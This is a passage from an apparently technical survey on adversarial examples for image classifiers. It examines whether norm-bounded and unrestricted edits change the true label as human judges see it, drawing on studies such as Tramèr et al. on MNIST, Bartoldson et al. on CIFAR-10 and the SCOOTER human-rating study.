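$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot$$

Here $\bot$ is the garbage class, so an edit that merely ruins the picture does not count.

The first definition describes an ordinary successful attack and relies on the usual assumption that edits within the budget don't change the true label. If that assumption holds, there are no invariance examples within the budget.

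The budget matters in the second definition too, because without it an attacker could replace a picture of an 8 with a picture of any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

PGD and similar attacks don't help find invariance examples, because they follow changes in the classifier's output, and in these examples the output should stay the same. The researcher has to look for edits that change what people see in the image, and then ask people whether the edits changed it.

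### Why no distance can replace the oracle

For each image $x$ with true label $y$, there is a smallest edit that turns it into another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert \Delta \rVert : \mathcal{O}(x + \Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

If a researcher trains a classifier to keep its label under every edit up to some size larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the classifier has to mislabel at least one image that people would assign to another class. If the researcher chooses a smaller size, harmless edits just above that size may still change the classifier's label. For example, shifting a digit by a few pixels can be a much larger edit under a pixel norm than adding the stroke that turns it into a different digit.

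A better measure of distance might seem to solve this. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes. That is, for any image $x$, any $x_1$ with the same true label and any $x_2$ with a different one,

$$\text{dist}(x, x_1) < \text{dist}(x, x_2)$$

They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof has two halves:

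1. Suppose someone has an aligned distance. They take one labelled example of each class, measure how far a new image is from each, and answer with the class of the nearest. The example from the right class is always the nearest, so the answer always matches the oracle.
2. Suppose someone has a perfect classifier instead. They define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives both the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

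Anyone who had the distance would therefore have no need to test classifiers with it, since they could already classify every image correctly.

The proof does not rule out that a small budget can work for the images in a test. An aligned distance has to put a white cat in snow closer to a black cat on a sofa than to a white dog in the same snow. A budget has to meet a much weaker condition, that $\varepsilon$ is below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ for the images in the test. Whether it does depends on the images, so researchers have to check it on them.

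In some photographs, even a small edit can change which object is shown. Tramèr and colleagues show an edit with an $\ell_2$ size of 19 that replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, though random noise of the same size is imperceptible. They expect the same problem in any collection with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small edit. They also cite earlier work in which an edit with an $\ell_\infty$ size of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. "Shower curtain" is an ImageNet class, so a classifier could reasonably give that answer.

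### Redrawing digits within the budget

To find out how often this happens, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, the only collection for which anyone had trained classifiers that withstand large budgets. They made invariance examples automatically, as follows:

1. Take training images of other digits, and rotate, shift, shear or resize them by amounts that don't change which digit people see.
2. Find the result that is closest to the original image.
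3. Move the original towards it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means blending the two images until the budget runs out. Under the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts how many pixels change, it means grouping the differing pixels into clusters and copying only the clusters that seem necessary to change the digit.

This does not use the target classifier, so the same edits can test any number of models. The successful $\ell_0$ edits changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average.

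One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unedited. The researchers counted a human label as changed if at least 70% of the answers gave the same new digit. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unedited digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Edit | Share that changed the human label |
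|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| $\ell_0$, automated | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.3, automated | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.4, automated | 37% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.4, by hand | 88% |

(For the $\ell_0$ edits, the paper also reports 34 unchanged labels and 18 without agreement. With the 55 changes, that makes 107 out of 100, so at least one of these counts is wrong.)

The result for 0.4 is less surprising given what the budget allows. Ink with a value of 1 can fade to 0.6, and blank background can rise from 0 to 0.4, so an editor can draw new strokes two-thirds as bright as the faded old ones. At 0.5, the editor could turn every digit made of pure ink and pure background into the same uniform grey, which nobody could label.

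The automated search reached only 37%, compared with 88% on the same budget, so it must have missed many edits that would have worked. Its rates are lower bounds on how many digits can change class, for the same reason that a failed attack doesn't prove a classifier robust. The 88% comes from only 50 digits, with a Wilson interval of 76% to 94%, but even the bottom of that range is far above 37%.

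One of the networks they tested had a certified accuracy of 87% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated edits of that size, the network's answers matched the original test labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade edits, its answers matched the human labels 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

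People changed their label on 37% of the automated edits and 88% of the handmade ones. A classifier that never changed its answer would therefore agree with people on 63% and 12% of the edits, the same results as the certified network. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same across a region in which the right answer changes.

Undefended networks did better on this test than robust ones. On the automated edits that had changed the human label at 0.4, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defence with a measured robust accuracy of 60% at that budget, did so 8% of the time. At 0.3, the undefended network scored 33%, while Binary-ABS and a network trained on PGD edits both scored zero. Those last figures are rough, because only 21 automated edits had succeeded at 0.3. But Tramèr and colleagues found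 the same pattern in networks that differed only in their training budget. The larger the budget, the less often the network's label matched the human label on the invariance examples. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

### How a classifier can be too robust

A network can miss the change from a 3 to a 5 and still label ordinary digits almost perfectly. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and in-between cases are rare, so a network can rely on features that happen to go with a digit without defining it. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and edits of size 0.4 don't easily change it.

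Tramèr and colleagues reduce this to a simple model. Let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Each input has a feature $x_1 = z/2$, whose sign is the true label, and a feature $x_2$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. In the real world, $x_2$ is almost unrelated to $z$, but in the cleaned-up dataset it nearly always equals $z$.

An edit just larger than 0.5 can push $x_1$ past zero and change the true label, while changing the sign of $x_2$ takes an edit of 1. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ therefore keeps its answer under every edit up to 0.99, and its robust accuracy on the dataset is almost perfect. But an attacker limited to edits of 0.99 can always change the true label without changing the classifier's answer, so the classifier's agreement with the oracle under attack is zero, which the usual test would not reveal.

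The model also suggests that varying irrelevant features during training could help. When the researchers rotated and shifted the training digits as well as attacking them, the networks' answers matched people's more often. Networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Photographs at the standard budget

A budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is far larger than the budgets researchers use on photographs, so the MNIST results might not carry over. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their network reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the best result at the time. They also fitted formulas for how robustness grows with network size and the amount and quality of training data. From these, they predicted that robust accuracy would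 level off near 90% even with unlimited computation, and they wanted to know why.

They had four raters label the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that their network got wrong under attack. Three were members of the research team and the fourth was GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images. The raters also marked each answer as low or high confidence. The three people then labelled the unedited versions.

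An edited image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule is lenient, to allow for raters who recognise an object but aren't sure of it, yet 727 images still failed. In about 280 of these (39%), most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the edit had produced a fairly clear picture of another class. The rest no longer showed any object clearly.

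| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network's robust accuracy | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Bartoldson and colleagues say that roughly 10% of the attacked images are invalid, which is slightly imprecise. The 727 images are 7.3% of the test set, and the figure near 10% is the average human error rate.

The human figures need more caution than the network's. The raters never saw the other 7,371 images, and the calculation assumes they would have labelled all of them correctly. On the 2,629 images they did see, they were right about 64% of the time on average, so most of the 90.46% comes from the assumption. The panel was also small and unusual, with three raters, all from the team that trained the network. The researchers have put some of the images online as a quiz so other people can try them.

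Some of the 727 images may have been difficult before anyone edited them. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it would have made about 630 of its 2,629 errors without an attack. The people were 25% less accurate on the edited images than on the originals, which implies they also got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and a blurry deer can be hard to tell from a horse at that size.

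Removing the invalid images may also overstate the network's accuracy. An attack that turned a horse into a dog shows only that this edit was invalid. Another edit within the budget may fool the network while the picture still shows a horse, but nobody searched for one. The network's accuracy against valid edits is still 73.71% if all 727 images have such an edit, and 80.98% if none do and the network counts as robust on them.

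Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%, is close to the level at which their formulas predict networks will stop improving. The match may be a coincidence, because the formulas describe networks facing attacks made against themselves, while the people faced attacks made against a network. People might do much worse against edits optimised to fool people.

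The study does establish that 100% is the wrong target at this budget. To reach it, a network would have to answer "horse" for pictures that people confidently call dogs. A network that keeps the old label on all 727 images scores better on the benchmark but has the fault that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST. Training can encourage this fault directly. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step attack used during training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the network still had to learn the label "horse".

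### Edits that change what people see

Several experiments before the CIFAR-10 study tested whether edits made with neural networks can influence people. The answer depends on which network makes the edit and what the researchers ask people to do.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made edits that fooled ten CNNs at once. They first blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye's loss of detail away from the centre of view. The edits could change each colour value by up to 32 levels out of 255. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then saw flashing patterns that cut short further processing. They had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

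A drop in accuracy alone would prove little, because any added pattern makes a picture harder to read, so the researchers also tested each edit upside down. The flipped pattern has almost the same statistics but no longer lines up with the photograph. It changed the answers of two networks that hadn't been used to make the edits, but only on fewer than 1.5% of images. The experiment used three pairs of classes, and most people took part in more than one, which gave 91 comparisons. In 61 of them, the person was less accurate with the unflipped edit than with the flipped one.

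In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane edited towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the edit's target class more often than chance would predict, so the edits did more than degrade the image.

Elsayed and colleagues asked whether they had fooled people or had simply changed the true class. They concluded that they had fooled people, because viewers with no time limit generally still gave the original label. This makes the unhurried viewer the oracle, which seems reasonable, although they checked it mainly by inspecting the pictures. A later test was more formal. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, gave 50 people unlimited time with cats and dogs edited at the same strength. They made errors on 13.5% of the properly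 edited images and 8.9% of the flipped ones. The edits therefore had some effect without time pressure, perhaps because they covered useful details, but the great majority of answers were still correct. (For brief viewing, the same paper estimates that the edits added between 4 and 9 percentage points to the error rate. That experiment appears to use the data from 2018.)

The main experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller edits, from 2 to 16 levels, and no time limit. In one experiment, people saw two edited versions of the same photograph side by side. If the photograph showed an omelette, for example, the researchers might push one version towards "cat" and the other towards a third class, then ask which looked more like a cat. With edits of only 2 levels, people chose the version pushed towards the class they were asked about on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%.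 A network that was not used to make the edits chose that version on 85.3% of trials.

The effect on people is tiny but statistically reliable, with 389 participants. It also depends on asking a question that people can't answer from the visible object. When people had to classify a single edited image, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. These edits therefore don't change the true label, and a classifier that changes its answer because of them has made a mistake.

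Robust networks produce very different edits. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran PGD on four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They recruited 119 people online, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. The edits had $\ell_2$ sizes of up to 30, while the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130. Random changes of size 30 don't stop people from recognising the object.

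Edits made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at size 30. When edits of the same size were made with the network trained at budget 3, people gave a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. They chose it 55% of the time when the edits started from photographs collected from the internet and social media. Blending in a real picture of the target class within the same budget had no effect, so using the network's gradients was a far more efficient way to change what people saw.

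The 90% overstates how often a new animal appeared, because people couldn't answer "none of these", so an unrecognisable picture would usually count as a change. The 60% is better evidence, since people are unlikely to pick the attacker's chosen class by chance. The short viewing time doesn't seem to explain the effect, which was much the same for times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

Edits still had to be about twice as large to cause the same disruption in people as in the robust network. So over a range of sizes, the edit fools the network but most people still see the original animal, and in that range the usual reading of a label change is right.

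More robust training does not always produce edits that affect people more. Edits made with the network trained at budget 10 disrupted human answers less than edits of the same size made with the network trained at budget 3.

Forced choices can make people and networks look more alike than they are. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate which label a network will give to an adversarial image, even when the image looks like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and highly variable, and that it fell to near chance once they controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answer options. They suspect people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

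This objection is weaker against the two experiments with controls. Elsayed and colleagues offered the same pair of answers for the flipped edits, and Gaziv and colleagues offered the same nine answers for edits made with the ordinary network. If the list of answers had produced the effect, the effect should have appeared with those edits too.

More recent work studies images that people disagree about. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, generated digits with a diffusion model, in some cases using one classifier to steer the image towards, say, a 3 and another to steer it towards a 7. These are new images rather than edits within a budget. After exclusions, 246 people had labelled 19,943 of them. For close to 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one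 of the two intended digits, though people often agreed on which one. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability on Facial Expressions* (2025) extends the approach to faces and also links networks' decision boundaries to human disagreement.

A classifier's confidence may be almost no guide to whether people agree on an image's label, unless someone has already collected human labels for similar images. Wei and colleagues compared how uncertain a standard CNN was about each digit with how much people disagreed about it. The rank correlation was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after they trained the network further on people's answers.

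### Are small budgets good enough?

Researchers who still use norm budgets reasonably reply that finding a classifier's mistakes doesn't require a perfect measure of visual similarity. A budget gives everyone the same rules, and if it is small, nearly every edit will leave the true label unchanged. On this view, edits that change the true label become common only when networks are so robust that little else can fool them, which would be a sign of progress.

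For ordinary networks, the evidence supports this reply. People made relatively few errors on single images edited by up to 16/255, twice the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and even much larger edits made with an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected them. When an edit within 8/255 changes an undefended network's answer, a researcher can safely call the new answer a mistake without asking anyone to check the image.

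The size of the budget only partly determines whether an edit changes what people see. At an $\ell_2$ size of 30, edits generated using an ordinary network did not change people's answers, while those generated using a robust network changed nearly all of them, so the same budget permits both kinds of edit. An attack on an ordinary network rarely finds edits that change what people see, because faint grain is enough to change the network's answer. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues could correctly report that people easily read their attacked MNIST digits at 0.25, even though a person with an image editor could turn about a quarter of the digits into different ones at 0.3.

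It is less clear how far the $\ell_2$ results apply to the usual budgets. An image in those experiments has 150,528 colour values, so an edit that changes every value by 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ size of about 12. The edits with the most striking effects were about two and a half times as large, so they don't show that 8/255 is too much for photographs of that resolution.

For robust networks on CIFAR-10, direct evidence shows that the approximation is poor. Of the images that Bartoldson and colleagues' network got wrong under attack, 28% no longer had their original label by the raters' rule. Excluding these images raised the network's robust accuracy by almost six points, while its lead over the previous record was under three. The ranking might still be right, since other strong networks may have a similar share of invalid images. But Bartoldson and colleagues checked only their own network,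 so their data can't show whether a new record comes from making fewer mistakes or from more often giving the same answer after the image has really changed.

The MNIST results also fit the claim that the problem grows with robustness, but they make that growth harder to regard as a sign of progress. As the training budget grew, the networks became worse at recognising digits that had really changed, yet their scores would have steadily improved on a benchmark that counts only sensitivity examples.

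A smaller budget would reduce the number of invalid successes, but it would also exclude larger edits that look just as harmless to people. Checking a sample is easier than giving up the budget. If people label 200 randomly chosen successful edits and find that 28% are invalid, the true share is probably within about six points of that. Invariance examples need a separate test, using edits made without the classifier, because a sample of successful attacks can never contain one.

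## Human judges for edits without a pixel limit

Some attacks, called unrestricted, have no perturbation budget. They recolour objects, alter textures, or use a diffusion model to redraw the whole picture. Researchers study them partly because adversarial training and certificates usually cover only edits within a stated budget. But without a budget, a test that checks only whether the label changes would almost always count replacing a photograph of a lizard with one of a bus as a success. The edit therefore needs some other restriction, and people have to judge whether that restriction worked.

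### Recolouring with ColorFool

Instead of a budget, Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, in *ColorFool*, use rules about which colours look natural. People notice green skin, but a wall or a curtain can be almost any colour. The attack runs as follows:

1. A segmentation network divides the image into regions and names each one (person, sky, wall and so on).
2. The software converts the image to the Lab colour space. Here $L$ is lightness, $a$ runs from green to red, and $b$ runs from blue to yellow. The attack never changes $L$, which preserves shapes and shading.
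3. The attack draws a random shift in $a$ and $b$ for each region. People keep their colours. Vegetation has to stay between green and yellow, and sky and water between green and blue. Every other region may take any colour.
4. On trial $n$ out of at most $N$, the attack multiplies the shifts by $n/N$, so early trials make only small changes.
5. The software converts the result back to an ordinary image and runs the target classifier. If the label has changed, the attack stops. Otherwise it draws new shifts.

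On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, this method changed an ordinary ResNet-50's label 91.7% of the time. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested a version without the special rules for people, vegetation, sky and water, which changed the label 94.8% of the time. Judging by label changes alone slightly favors this second version, even though it may turn a face green.

### Redrawing with a diffusion model

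Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, describe an attack as drawing images from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x)$$

The first, $p_{\text{vic}}$, is high for images that the target classifier gives the wanted wrong class. The second, $p_{\text{dis}}$, is high for images close to the original. Penalising the squared $\ell_2$ size of an edit amounts to using a Gaussian distribution around the original for $p_{\text{dis}}$. Their method, known as AdvPP, uses a diffusion model instead:

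1. Take a diffusion model trained on many images and train it further on the one photograph under attack, so that it generates variations of that photograph.
2. Generate an image from this model using classifier guidance, with the target classifier as the guide and the wrong class as the goal. The gradient passes through a one-step estimate of the finished image, as in the first repair from *GradCheck*, and a number $c$ sets the strength of the guidance.

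The edit preserves the photograph's content only if the diffusion model keeps the edited image close enough to the original. With a large $c$, the edited image could actually show the wrong class, and the label change would still count as a success.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could spot the edits by showing annotators 1,000 original photographs, each beside its edited version, and asking which one a computer had modified. An annotator guessing at random would pick the original half the time. The comparison included ColorFool and two other recolouring attacks, NCF and cAdv.

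| Attack | Fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 | Annotator picked the original |
|---|---|---|
| NCF | 94.2% | 2.6% |
| cAdv | 93.3% | 16.9% |
| ColorFool | 90.4% | 6.7% |
| AdvPP, $c = 5$ | 84.5% | 31.2% |
| AdvPP, $c = 10$ | 88.4% | 28.3% |
| AdvPP, $c = 20$ | 91.3% | 25.4% |

The success rates differ by at most ten points against the classifier, but by a factor of twelve against people. Even at the weakest setting, annotators correctly identified the edited photograph about 69% of the time, so Zhang and colleagues are generous in calling their edits "minimally detectable".

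### Three questions for a viewer

Researchers often say that an unrestricted edit should look harmless to people. That can mean at least three things:

- The true label is the same as before.
- The image looks natural, as if it could be an ordinary photograph.
- A viewer can't tell that anyone has edited it.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a lizard that six different attacks edited successfully. NCF's version has prominent, unrealistic red colouring. The table compares this version with two imaginary edits of the same photograph to show how the answers can differ.

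| Edited version | Still a lizard? | Looks natural? | Edit noticeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong red colouring (NCF) | Yes | No | Yes |
| A slightly different green | Yes | Yes | Only beside the original |
| A convincing snake in its place | No | Yes | Only beside the original |

Someone asked only whether an image looks natural or edited would give the same answers for the last two versions, even though one of them no longer shows the lizard. The red version looks unnatural and edited, but a classifier that calls it a bus is still wrong.

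Even the first question needs answer options as detailed as the classifier's own classes. The ImageNet class for this photograph is "green lizard", and ImageNet has several other lizard classes. A judge choosing between "lizard" and "dog" would have no trouble with the red version, but one choosing among species might reasonably use colour.

Real photographs can fail the second question too. For example, indoor lighting can turn a whole picture yellow, and Fazlija and colleagues warn their participants about this.

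### The 2018 contest

In 2018, Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest. Defenders would submit a classifier that told birds from bicycles and could decline to answer when unsure. Attackers could submit any image, made by any method, as long as human judges agreed that it clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. An attacker beat a defence if the classifier confidently put such an image in the wrong class. Defenders also had to keep answering on ordinary photographs, so they couldn't win by declining everything.

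These rules address only the first of the three questions. They would allow a bright purple bicycle or a drawing of a bicycle. Restricting the task to two very different classes avoids most of the trouble with near-synonyms and closely related species, but it leaves open how such rules would work for ImageNet's thousand classes.

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines unrestricted adversarial images as those on which the classifier and the oracle disagree. Its method generates new pictures with a diffusion model, steered partly by a prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one, such as "banana and burger". The prompt names both because real photographs that fool classifiers often contain something typical of the wrong class. But if a banana is plainly visible beside the burger, "banana" is an acceptable answer. The success rate counts every answer other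 than the intended class as an error, so it doesn't separate acceptable answers from real mistakes. Collins and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in one set of images, where visible flaws "artificially inflate" the success rate.

### The SCOOTER study

SCOOTER is a procedure for measuring whether people notice unrestricted edits. Fazlija and colleagues used it to test six attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models:

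- SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image at random, for up to 1,000 trials.
- cAdv recolours parts of the image with a network trained to colour photographs.
- NCF gives each region colours taken from real photographs of similar things.
- DiffAttack adds an adversarial signal during the steps of a diffusion model.
- AdvPP is the method described above.
- ACA converts the image to a diffusion model's compressed internal representation, alters that, and generates a picture from it.

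(At least two methods go by the name DiffAttack. Fazlija and colleagues credit one by Kang and colleagues, while Collins and colleagues use the name for one by Chen and colleagues, so anyone comparing results should check the code.)

The target classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The team selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence. They excluded photographs containing objects from more than one ImageNet class, because an edit could change the classifier's answer to another correct label. They also excluded photographs with watermarks, filters or other signs of editing, because people might rightly call them modified.

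Participants joined through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each first had to pass a colour-vision test and then find the edited image in at least five out of six pairs. They then rated 106 images one at a time: 50 real photographs, 50 successful edits from a single attack and six attention checks. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants rated randomly chosen images and did not see each edit beside its original.

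After exclusions, 346 people remained: 74 for SemanticAdv, 61 each for cAdv and NCF, and 50 for each diffusion attack. They gave 17,300 ratings of real images and 17,300 of edited images.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

If people can't notice an edit, edited and real images should get nearly the same ratings. But the lack of a statistically significant difference between the average ratings doesn't show that the edits are unnoticeable, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a large difference.

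An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Let $\Delta = \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{edited}}$ be the gap between the average ratings. The researcher chooses in advance the largest gap that would still count as practically the same, which is 0.2 in SCOOTER. The data then have to rule out both of these possibilities:

$$\Delta \leq -0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta \geq 0.2$$

At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Three invented studies show how the two kinds of test can disagree:

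| Observed gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.16 to 1.16 | No | Not shown |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | No | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |

The first study is too imprecise to answer the question. The third is precise enough to detect a real difference, but that difference is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

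Fazlija and colleagues chose the margin of 0.2 by repeatedly drawing groups of 50 from the participants in the first three experiments and measuring how far the average rating of real photographs moved. It stayed within about 0.2 of its usual value. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings vary by chance, which may differ from the smallest gap that would matter to someone trying to hide an edit. The choice of margin makes no difference for these six attacks, because all their gaps are much larger than 0.2.

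### The ratings

Success rates in the table are shares of the 2,966 photographs.

| Attack | Success rate | Real images | Edited images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

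No attack came close to equivalence, and even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the margin. Fazlija and colleagues base their conclusion on the failure of all six tests to rule out a gap above 0.2. That failure alone doesn't show that the gap is above 0.2, and equivalence testing is meant to prevent this kind of inference from a non-significant result. Their conclusion is still right, because the p-values all round to 1.000, so the reverse test, of whether the gap exceeds 0.2, would give p-values close to zero.

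The average rating for real photographs also varied between experiments and was lowest in those on AdvPP and ACA. Participants in those two experiments took longer over each image, and Fazlija and colleagues think the less obvious edits made them suspicious of all the images. A rating of −0.52 is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the 0.59 for real images.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the classifier isn't associated with being hard to notice. Among these six attacks, the more successful ones seem easier to notice. NCF fooled the classifier most often and had the largest gap, while AdvPP had the lowest success rate and the smallest gap. The rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.71, though with so few attacks that could be chance.

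The results may depend on the target classifier. AdvPP fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 at least 84.5% of the time in its creators' tests, but only 8.1% of the time against the robust classifier used here. cAdv's success rate fell from 93.3% to 30.8%, while NCF's hardly changed. The photographs also differed, but Fazlija and colleagues suggest that attacks may need more obvious edits to fool a robust classifier. People might find edits made against an ordinary classifier harder to spot.

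Participants also knew that many images were edited. They had instructions on what to look for and a leaderboard that rewarded correct ratings. Someone scrolling past the same pictures online would probably notice less. The entry test might have selected unusually observant people, but that seems to have had little effect. When the team added seven people who had found only four of the six edited images, cAdv's average changed from −1.67 to −1.65.

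### What the ratings leave out

The SCOOTER ratings measure whether people notice an edit, and nobody in the study had to say what the images showed. An image can get a low rating and keep its true label, as with the red lizard, and a high rating wouldn't prove that the label still applied. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. Some of them may no longer show the original class, in which case the classifier's new answer could be right.

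The ratings also combine the second and third questions, because people who can't see the original can usually detect an edit only when something looks unnatural. The instructions list unnatural colouring as a sign of editing. Zhang and colleagues' side-by-side test comes closer to testing only whether people can tell the images apart, but it also leaves out the true label.

What to ask human judges depends on the claim. An edit meant to get a banned picture past an automatic filter has to keep the picture's content, but it may not matter that people can see the editing. An edit meant to make a human reviewer accept an altered photograph as genuine has to go unnoticed. To show that a classifier has made a mistake, a researcher needs the edited image's true label.

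### Replacing the raters with software

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so researchers would like a cheaper judge. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same rating task to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images and text. The model rated each image separately. Rating 2,966 images would have cost about $4.90. The team counted a rating as correct if it was positive for a real image or negative for an edited one.

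| Images | People's average | GPT-4o's average | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |

GPT-4o consistently detected the edits from four of the six attacks. It did worst on AdvPP, which people also found hardest, and on average rated AdvPP's edits as more likely real than modified. So researchers can probably skip a human study if GPT-4o detects an attack's edits, but people may still notice edits that it rates as real.

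Comparing GPT-4o's ratings of edited images with its ratings of real ones would have prevented part of the error. GPT-4o was very confident about real photographs, so the gap between its ratings of real and AdvPP images was 1.31, slightly larger than the human gap of 1.11. A newer model may do better, but someone would have to check it against human ratings first, preferably on the attacks that are hardest to notice.

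Automatic measures of image quality were much worse substitutes for human judges. Fazlija and colleagues combined seven of them, and the combination ranked NCF first and AdvPP and ACA last, nearly the reverse of the human order. One of the seven was a Fréchet distance like FID, but computed with features from a different network, DINOv2. Lower values are supposed to mean more realistic images, and the distance was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP.

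Sample size may explain part of the reversed order. Fazlija and colleagues computed the measures only on successful edits, about 2,735 images for NCF but 241 for AdvPP, and Fréchet distances tend to be higher for small samples. A fairer comparison would use the same number of images from each attack. Without one, the reversed order is weak evidence about the measures themselves, but it is a good reason not to rely on them when they are computed this way.

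### Asking people for the label

Judges can check the true label by simply naming what they see. In a separate experiment on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues made 1,800 edits with each of four attacks and had five annotators say which digit they saw. They adjusted each attack until people still gave the original digit about 90% of the time, then compared the attacks' success rates against an adversarially trained network. This makes the comparison much fairer, because no attack can raise its success rate by producing more images that people no longer read as the original digit.

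PGD fooled the network on 25.3% of images, and people kept the original label on 88.4%. The new method's figures were 100% and 92.6%. So 92.6% of its edits fooled the network without changing the digit people saw, while PGD's share can't be higher than 25.3%. The 100% is partly due to the procedure, which discards candidates that don't fool the network. Zhang and colleagues also refined these edits to improve their quality, which may have raised the 92.6% figure.

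Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, did a smaller check using photographs covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns, like those in some CAPTCHAs. Six people labelled 25 images at each of four levels of opacity, from no pattern to about half opacity, choosing from ten classes with no time limit. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every level, while an ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even with the faintest pattern. The edits are obvious and unnatural, but they don't change the true label, so they are valid tests of a classifier.

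The check used only six people and 25 images, giving 150 answers per level, and answers about the same picture or from the same person aren't independent. The task was also easier than the paper's main experiments, which use all of ImageNet's thousand classes. People who can tell a fish from a parachute through a pattern might not be able to tell two breeds of dog apart. Zimmerli and colleagues also report that even the best models misclassified about 13% of images that people identify correctly at the highest opacity. But the models labelled the full image collection and the people only a small sample, so this compares average accuracies, not answers to the same pictures.

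## Checking an edit with a second classifier

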